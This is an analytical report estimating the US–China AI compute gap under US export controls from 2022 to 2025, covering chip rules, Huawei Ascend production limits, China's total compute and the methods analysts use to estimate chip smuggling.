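# Estimates of the US–China AI compute gap under export controls, 2022–2025

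## The export rules, the chips they covered and how compute is counted

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence. These chips supply compute, the computing power used to train AI models and run them for users. The American company Nvidia is the leading designer of such chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese counterpart. The US government says the restrictions are meant to keep advanced computing away from China's armed forces, weapons programmes and surveillance systems. Exporters must apply for a licence, and the government starts from a presumption of refusal.

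There is no complete public count of the AI chips in China. Analysts build estimates from company accounts, indictments, factory capacity and press reports, and their results differ widely. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many chips smugglers moved, but much of the difference comes from counting different things or choosing a unit that favours one kind of chip over another.

### The rules, 2022 to 2025

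The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

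Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, and its successor, the H100, exceeded both limits. Nvidia needed to get under only one of them, so it slowed the links between chips, left their arithmetic speed largely unchanged, and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. The slower links were a handicap because training a large model means splitting the work over thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the H800's link speed at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900, while *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 300. The 400 figure is probably better, because Zhao and his co-authors work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and trained a model on 2,048 of these chips.

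A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed would no longer be a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old arithmetic limit or a new limit on performance density (arithmetic per unit of silicon area). The new rule covered the A800 and the H800. CSIS reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the new limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers had by then bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

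The 2023 package also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were to be delivered. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could no longer buy H100s without a licence, but it could still rent time on H100s owned by someone else.

Nvidia's next chip for China was a redesign called the H20. It had only about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of the H200, an improved version of Nvidia's H100, but unusually fast memory. Chinese firms bought roughly 1.5 million H20s before April 2025.

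In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls from finished chips to a component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) set a limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory area, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The bureau reasoned that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM. The rule applies to memory sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the whole chip, so Nvidia could keep shipping H20s with their HBM inside.

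In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. In August, the bureau approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip on condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Chinese regulators then restricted H20 imports, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire thinks the restrictions were almost certainly a bargaining move to obtain better chips.

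On 8 December 2025 the US administration announced that it would approve sales to China of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power. In April 2026 ChinaTalk still found the H200 orders unconfirmed and left them out of its count. The approval matters a great deal for policy after 2025, but it doesn't change estimates of what China had legally bought by the end of that year.

### What an AI chip consists of

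"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device that goes into a server, and the difference matters when estimating production. Epoch AI describes the finished device as a package containing a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it. The HBM stores data and sends it to the logic die through thousands of short, densely packed wires. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with copper wiring.

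A single logic die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so recent designs put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also has two logic dies. The H100 and H200 use the same logic die, but the H100 has five stacks of HBM and the H200 has six of a more advanced type.

Logic dies without memory are useless for this purpose, and so is memory without logic dies. If each chip needs $d$ logic dies and $m$ stacks of HBM, and the maker has $D$ working dies and $M$ working stacks, then the most it can finish is

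$$\text{chips} = \min\left(\frac{D}{d}, \frac{M}{m}\right),$$

minus whatever it spoils in packaging. Take a maker with 100,000 logic dies and 240,000 HBM stacks, whose chip needs two of the former and eight of the latter. The dies would be enough for 50,000 chips and the memory for 30,000. It will finish 30,000, and 40,000 good logic dies will sit in a warehouse.

US export controls limit both parts of this formula. Controls on chipmaking machinery limit production at SMIC, the foundry that makes logic dies for Huawei in China, and the December 2024 rule restricts the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM has lately been the tighter limit for Huawei, so an estimate of its logic dies can be well above any plausible number of finished chips.

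### The H100-equivalent

An A100, an H20 and an Ascend 910C differ too much for a simple headcount to mean anything. Most analysts therefore convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e, using the rate at which each chip can perform 8-bit operations:

$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the H100}}$$

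Epoch AI counts only "dense" operations, not the higher rates that manufacturers quote for calculations where many of the numbers are zero. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is closely related to the arithmetic test in the export rules. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the 2022 threshold of 600 trillion is about 0.3 H100e. The A100, at 0.32 H100e, was just above the threshold.

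ChinaTalk, working from Epoch AI's data, gives the following figures for Nvidia chips that Chinese customers bought legally. The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and the Chinese share is hard to isolate.

| Chip | Number bought | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 0.32 | 62,000 |
| A800 | 121,000 | 0.32 | 38,000 |
| H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |
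| H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |

Chinese firms bought nearly thirteen times as many H20s as H800s and got less than twice the H100e.

Comparing chips by arithmetic speed is reasonable for training, because arithmetic speed is usually what limits it. A finished model, however, produces its answer one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read a lot of data from memory but do comparatively little arithmetic, so memory speed limits how fast the model runs. ChinaTalk concedes that the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at this work, although it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 when the two are compared by arithmetic speed.

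Prices also suggest that the H100-equivalent (H100e) understates the H20's value. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on H20s by Epoch AI's count, or about $80,000 per H100e. In the same study's smuggling cases, H100s are valued at about $25,000 each before the smugglers' markup. Part of the difference must be scarcity, since Chinese firms could not legally buy H100s. But they were probably also paying for the H20's memory bandwidth, which the unit ignores.

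The H100e conversion also leaves out networking. It counts an H800 as exactly 1.0 despite the chip's slower links, so it misses the whole effect of the 2022 rule on that chip. It leaves out software and reliability as well, which favours Huawei. Huawei's programming tools are far less mature than Nvidia's, and developers get less of the theoretical performance out of its chips. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, although its theoretical performance is roughly 80 percent of the H100's. An H100e total therefore understates what China's H20s can do when running models and probably overstates what its Huawei chips can do on almost any task.

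The estimated gap also depends on whether compute is measured at 8 bits or 4. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate much faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, while neither the H100 nor Huawei's 2025 chips support 4-bit calculation natively. The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the American advantage in compute produced during 2026 would be 21 times with Blackwells measured at 8 bits and 49 times with the same chips measured at 4 bits. The institute generally prefers the 8-bit figure for training because developers were not yet known to train large models in 4-bit arithmetic.

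### Stock, additions, remote access and training compute

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from comparing figures that measure different things. A country or company's compute stock is all the compute it holds on a given date, while its annual additions are what it makes or buys in one year. Each year's stock should equal the previous year's stock plus additions, minus chips that have failed or gone out of use. Estimators often skip the subtraction because they lack data, as ChinaTalk does.

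McGuire calculates that Huawei produced only about 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2025, even on generous assumptions. This figure compares two companies' output in one year. It does not measure China's share of the world's stock of compute, because China by then also held Nvidia chips accumulated over several years and chips from smaller Chinese makers.

Chinese companies also use chips in data centres outside China, a practice known as remote access. Renting these chips is generally legal, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 would have limited remote access, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule. ChinaTalk includes remote access in its total for China, whereas Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically entered the country. Both choices are valid, but a total that includes remote access measures what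 Chinese developers can use, and a data centre's owner can also rent the same chips to American customers. Adding up national totals on this basis therefore risks counting some chips twice.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a single model. H100e instead measures how fast a stock of chips can compute. A developer with a small stock can therefore reach a large total by running its chips for longer.

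The standard rule for estimating it is

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of training text, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

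"Active" matters for models like DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only 37 billion of them. DeepSeek's technical report on the model gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure eighteen times too high.

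Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, their estimate comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule probably gives a lower figure because it leaves out the work of relating each token to those before it, which grows with the length of the text. For the other three models in their comparison, the rule's results range from a fifth too low to a tenth too high. The rule is therefore accurate enough to compare models whose training compute differs several times over, but not to rank models that are close.

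The rule covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts and the compute later used to serve users. DeepSeek-V3's run used 2,048 H800s, less than 2 percent of the H800s that Chinese customers bought, by ChinaTalk's estimate. At their full 8-bit rate, those 2,048 chips could have done the arithmetic in a little over nine days, though no real cluster sustains its peak rate.

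The first rules also allowed the H800. Its arithmetic performance matched the H100's, and Chinese firms could buy it legally until the October 2023 rules took effect. In the dispute over whether the controls worked, DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on H800s, is therefore much better evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rule than about what Chinese developers could do with the chips that remained legal after it closed.

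## How many AI chips Huawei could make

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 to 1 million, and the best supported are near 800,000. Even at 800,000, Huawei would have produced only about a twentieth as much compute as Nvidia, so the choice of estimate hardly changes the estimated American lead. The count is more useful for working out what limited Huawei's production and whether that limit would last.

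### Rival figures for 2025

The lowest figure came from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's capacity for the year would be "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) adds that he also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly.

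People familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg a higher number that September, in a story that Gulf News ran as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. They expected Huawei to make about 300,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, with 200,000 for customers and 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. They also expected up to 1 million logic dies across the Ascend line, including inventory. Each 910C uses two dies, so 300,000 of them would leave up to 400,000 dies for other chips, such as the older 910B, which uses one.

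The most detailed estimate is in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They put shipments at 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If the other 152,000 were 910Bs, the 2025 total required 1.46 million dies. That is about one and a half times the Bloomberg figure for dies, so the estimates are much closer than the figures of 805,000 and 300,000 suggest.

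In December 2025, McGuire ran two cases: a median of 400,000 chips and a high case of 800,000. He called the high case double the highest public estimate, but SemiAnalysis's published figure for 2025 is 805,000. McGuire credits the firm with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips that year. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and covers only the chips that Chinese-made memory could support. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, predicted in May that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascends. So McGuire's high case for 2025 is close to what others thought most likely.

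Epoch AI later settled on an estimate of 800,000 Ascend chips, compared with 4.5 million Nvidia chips. In a report to the US government, which the news outlet The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025.

| Source of estimate | Date | Chips in 2025 | Chips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakesh, Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | All Ascends |
| Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | All Ascends |
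| Bloomberg's sources | September 2025 | 300,000 | 910C only |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascends |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 910C only |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 910C only |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1,000,000 | All Huawei AI chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | All Ascends |

The highest estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nvidia did no modelling of its own and drew on SemiAnalysis, CSIS and several Wall Street firms. Epoch AI's accounts of Huawei's memory start from the stockpile figure that SemiAnalysis published.

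Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips was very probably too low, judging by Huawei's sales. The company took in $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Arámburo summarised for Reuters. A 910C board sold for around 90,000 yuan (about $13,000) at the start of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). At that price, $7.5 billion would buy nearly 600,000 boards. This estimate is crude because the revenue may include networking equipment and probably leaves out chips that Huawei kept for itself. But to take in that much from 200,000 chips, Huawei would have had to sell them for $37,500 each, almost three times the going price.

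### Logic dies from TSMC and SMIC

Huawei obtained a large stock of dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that also makes Nvidia's chips. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, so Huawei bought through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which ordered about $500 million of wafers (the silicon discs that foundries cut into dies). *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the total at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

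That stock could have covered everything Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, the chips finished in those two years contained about 2 million dies. Packaging also destroys some dies. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that CSIS's industry sources thought roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, Huawei would have used about 2.7 million dies.

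The estimate of 805,000 does not depend on SMIC, the Chinese foundry, having made Ascends in volume, and the physical evidence suggests that it had not. By April 2025 the US government, the analysis firm TechInsights and others had obtained samples of the 910B and 910C, and Patel and colleagues report that every sample contained TSMC dies. TechInsights found TSMC parts in the 910C again in October, along with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter to the commerce secretary from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

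SMIC's potential is the least settled part of the model. Its output of working dies is

$$\text{dies per year} = 12 \times \text{wafers per month} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{yield},$$

where yield is the share of dies that work. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Epoch AI gives the area of a 910C die as about 665 square millimetres, which means about 80 fit on a standard wafer. Rakesh estimated the yield at around 30 percent. If SMIC gave a tenth of its 2025 capacity to Ascends, it would make

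$$12 \times 4{,}500 \times 80 \times 0.3 \approx 1.3\ \text{million dies},$$

or enough for 650,000 910Cs a year before packaging losses. Small changes in yield or allocation would add hundreds of thousands more. This is why Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck, even though they expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026.

There are reasons to doubt that SMIC had so much to spare. The House committee cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, which would be odd if capacity were plentiful. Huawei also gave its next chip, the Ascend 950, two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of 665. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield. If defects fall evenly across a wafer at density $D$, a die of area $A$ escapes them with probability

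$$Y = e^{-DA},$$

so a process that yields 30 percent at 665 square millimetres yields about 48 percent at 400. More of the smaller dies fit on the wafer, too. Together the two effects raise the number of working dies per wafer from about 24 to about 70.

McGuire goes further, suggesting that the 950's lower processing power compared with the 910C could mean SMIC made few or none of the earlier Ascends. The smaller die is consistent with SMIC having struggled to make the larger one, but it doesn't show that SMIC couldn't make dies in quantity once Huawei had designed around the problem.

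### The memory stockpile

Huawei also stocked up on HBM. Samsung alone sent China 11.4 million stacks, by Patel and colleagues' count, and 7 million of those went out in the single month between the announcement of the US memory controls and their enforcement in December 2024. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million. A 910C uses eight stacks, so

$$\frac{13\ \text{million}}{8} \approx 1.6\ \text{million chips}.$$

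This leaves nothing for packaging losses, and assumes that Huawei got every stack. Epoch AI allows for both. It assumes that 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 on roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. With a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, that comes to

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6\ \text{million stacks}.$$

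Huawei would have entered 2026 with 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses.

This is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' claim that Huawei had dies for many more chips in 2025 and was short only of memory. If Epoch AI is right about the leftover memory, either something else also slowed production or Huawei was deliberately saving memory. Packaging is a plausible bottleneck, since Bloomberg's sources blamed part of the 910C shortage on the difficulty of joining two dies in one package. They said output improved meaningfully over the summer.

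Some HBM kept reaching China after the controls took effect. Patel and colleagues traced one route through CoAsia, Samsung's distributor in Greater China, and the Taiwanese design firm Faraday. Faraday had Samsung's HBM packaged with a cheap logic die, because the controls covered HBM sold on its own but not low-performance finished chips. Buyers in China could then melt the solder and recover the memory. By September, Patel and colleagues believed this route had closed, though perhaps not others.

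For the longer term, Huawei depended on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, for HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SMIC's dies could have supported more than 5 million 910Cs. Patel and colleagues therefore forecast that, without smuggling, Ascend output would fall in 2026.

### Did output fall in 2026?

Apparently not. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly double the 2025 figure, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship that many. Epoch AI divides the total by type of memory:

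| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, not true HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half the total comes from the 950PR, a chip that needs no scarce memory. Huawei designed it for "prefill", the stage in which a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950PR made up most of Huawei's AI chip orders for 2026, according to the Financial Times report, even though Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. They may still have been right about the limits of slower memory.

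Without the 950PR, Huawei is forecast to make 750,000 chips with true HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than the 805,000 Ascends of 2025. With the 950PR, the number of chips would nearly double to 1.5 million, but compute would rise by only about half. Epoch AI converts the 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 580,000 for the SemiAnalysis mix of chips in 2025.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 250,000 to 300,000, but this is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT with four larger HBM stacks, whereas the 910C needs eight stacks.

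CXMT's progress was also slow. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM. About 35 percent of its HBM dies worked, and 70 percent of the stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of around 25 percent. Ordinary memory was more profitable and gave over three times as many bits per wafer, so CXMT had little commercial reason to hurry. In April, Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* reported further delay.

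*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Huawei calls the memory in both versions of the 950 its own HBM but has not disclosed who makes it. Epoch AI infers from the 950PR's bandwidth and a purported photograph that the chip uses memory slower than HBM.

The 950DT is the least certain part of the 2026 estimate because Huawei did not plan to release it until the fourth quarter. If none shipped, the total would still be 1.18 million, well above the 2025 total. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out during 2026, so some of the year's growth came from memory that Huawei cannot replace domestically.

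### Huawei as a rival to Nvidia

The best argument that Huawei was catching up is based on whole systems rather than individual chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks with optical connections, so that every chip can exchange data quickly with every other. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that the CloudMatrix has almost twice the computing power of the NVL72, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. It also uses 4.1 times as much electricity, but they don't consider this a serious handicap in China because the country has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has.

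President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China after concluding that the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), citing one person familiar with the deliberations. Officials also believed that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, but Huawei was reportedly planning 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*.

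Nvidia had lobbied for the sales on similar grounds. In a report to the government, it warned that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand." The chip policy researcher Lennart Heim drew the opposite conclusion from the stockpile. He told The Wire China that if Huawei could make so many chips at home, it would have had no reason to turn to TSMC.

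The officials' production estimate is hard to reconcile with the memory supply. Two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than the stockpile held before Huawei had used any of it. "A few million" is a plausible estimate of how many chips could be made with SMIC's dies, so officials may have counted logic dies and overlooked memory. Their total was closer than SemiAnalysis's to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, but most of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate are less powerful than the 910C.

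A CloudMatrix does outperform an NVL72, but it uses more than five times as many chips, as the House Select Committee on China objected, and Huawei was short of chips. All 653,000 of the 910Cs in the SemiAnalysis estimate would fill about 1,700 CloudMatrix systems. Reports cited by McGuire suggest that 80 percent of Nvidia's 4.5 million chips in 2025 were Blackwells, enough for 50,000 NVL72s.

McGuire estimates Huawei's total 2025 compute output at under 3 percent of Nvidia's in his median case and about 5 percent in his high case. The high figure better fits the evidence for about 800,000 chips, although it is slightly generous because it assumes that all of them were 910Cs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites public estimates that US firms would outproduce Chinese firms by at least 20 to 1 in 2025, after adjusting for performance, and by at least 50 to 1 in 2026.

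That widening now looks overstated, at least for the two leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will have just under 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within its uncertainty range. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power. Huawei nearly doubled its production but didn't gain on Nvidia, which was moving to much faster chips.

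All these ratios use the chips' theoretical performance. If the 910C delivers only 60 percent of an H100's performance in use, instead of the theoretical 80 percent, McGuire's 5 percent falls to a little under 4 percent. Training on Ascends was harder still. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

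## How much AI compute China had by the end of 2025

At the end of 2025 China probably had AI compute equal to about 2 million H100 equivalents on its own territory, or a tenth of the world total. Its companies could use perhaps another million in data centres abroad. Legal imports and Huawei's chips, the best documented part of the domestic total, come to about 1.2 million. Published totals differ mostly because analysts disagree about what else to count.

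### Counting the chips

The most complete count is by Aqib Zakaria, who published it in ChinaTalk in April 2026. He added up four sources of compute:

| Source | Median H100e | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
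| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The overall range appears to come from adding up the four low ends, which total about 1.8 million, and the four high ends, which total 4.8 million. That is too wide for a 90 percent range unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, roughly 2.2 to 4 million would be closer. Zakaria claims only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude, though.

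Legal imports are the most certain part of the estimate because the sellers are public companies that publish their accounts. Nvidia supplied nearly all of these chips, and AMD added only about 22,000 H100e.

Chinese-made chips come mostly from Huawei, at least in terms of compute:

| Maker | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 |
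| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren | 195,000 | 36,700 |

Huawei's Chinese competitors together sold almost as many chips as Huawei but provided less than a quarter of the compute. Their average chip provides 0.17 H100e, slightly more than Nvidia's H20. The figures for some of the smallest makers stop in June 2025, so the true year-end total is a little higher.

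RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a larger number for Huawei alone, about 1 million H100e from the dies it obtained from TSMC. But RAND converted a stockpile of roughly 3 million dies, whereas Zakaria counted finished chips, which contain about 1.9 million dies.

Remote access is the largest and least certain item. Zakaria assigned ranges to known projects by ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, then did the same for data centres elsewhere. The biggest unknown was a cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, with the American cloud company Oracle. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements. His median may be somewhat early for the end of 2025. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, gives about 1 million H100e of remote access for 2026, rising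 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. This seems wrong, because training needs fast links between the chips in a cluster, and the distance to Beijing hardly slows a run that stays inside one building in Johor. A commenter on the article made much the same objection and suggested that restrictions on sending Chinese user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

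### The demand-side estimate

The next day, Nick Corvino published a second estimate in ChinaTalk, based on workloads instead of chips. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and the two men say they compared their work only after both had finished.

Corvino first estimated how much compute China needs to run chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and so on. His answer was 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Deployed chips are often idle, especially at night, so he divided by 55 percent and got 431,000. For training, he started from the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for DeepSeek-V3, raised them by half because he suspected under-reporting, and scaled up to the whole industry. This added 128,000 H100e, for a total of about 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any given moment:

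$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8\ \text{million H100e}.$$

The agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence for either one. Corvino based the 20 percent figure on conversations and on the range others had proposed, and he considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of chips doing anything at a given moment, but his 558,000 already includes chips that are idle overnight or between training runs. The chips actually at work amount to 237,000 H100e for running models and, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training. Dividing their sum by 20 percent gives

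$$\frac{237{,}000 + 34{,}000}{0.20} \approx 1.4\ \text{million H100e},$$

which is half the published figure. So the demand-side estimate, on its own assumptions, points to a smaller stock than Zakaria's.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts extrapolate from the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed attempt. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input (such as the size of an order) at random from a plausible range and records the spread of totals. As a rough check, CNAS also found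 132 listings for restricted chips on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

Zakaria took the CNAS median for 2024 and counted every chip as an H100. But about a third of the chips in the CNAS model were A100s, and Epoch AI converts the estimate to only 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Zakaria's own simulation gave 312,000. This result is sensitive to single cases, and he raised it from 240,000 after US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over the diversion of about $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

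Epoch AI estimated the same quantity from two directions. One starts with diversion, meaning chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China. Its researchers compiled a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for almost 90 percent of that. Some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, but other smuggling has gone undetected. In simplified form,

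$$\text{smuggled H100e} = \frac{\text{alleged H100e} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{detection rate}}.$$

If half the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent, Epoch AI's median, gives 564,000 H100e. A rate of 10 percent gives 1.4 million, and a rate of 80 percent gives 176,000. These figures are close to the results of the full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the detection rate, which Epoch AI based largely on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It also gives inconsistent upper bounds for the rate, 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note.

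The other approach uses resale inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, drawing on press interviews with dealers. It assumed 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the total to account for buyers who arrange imports without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

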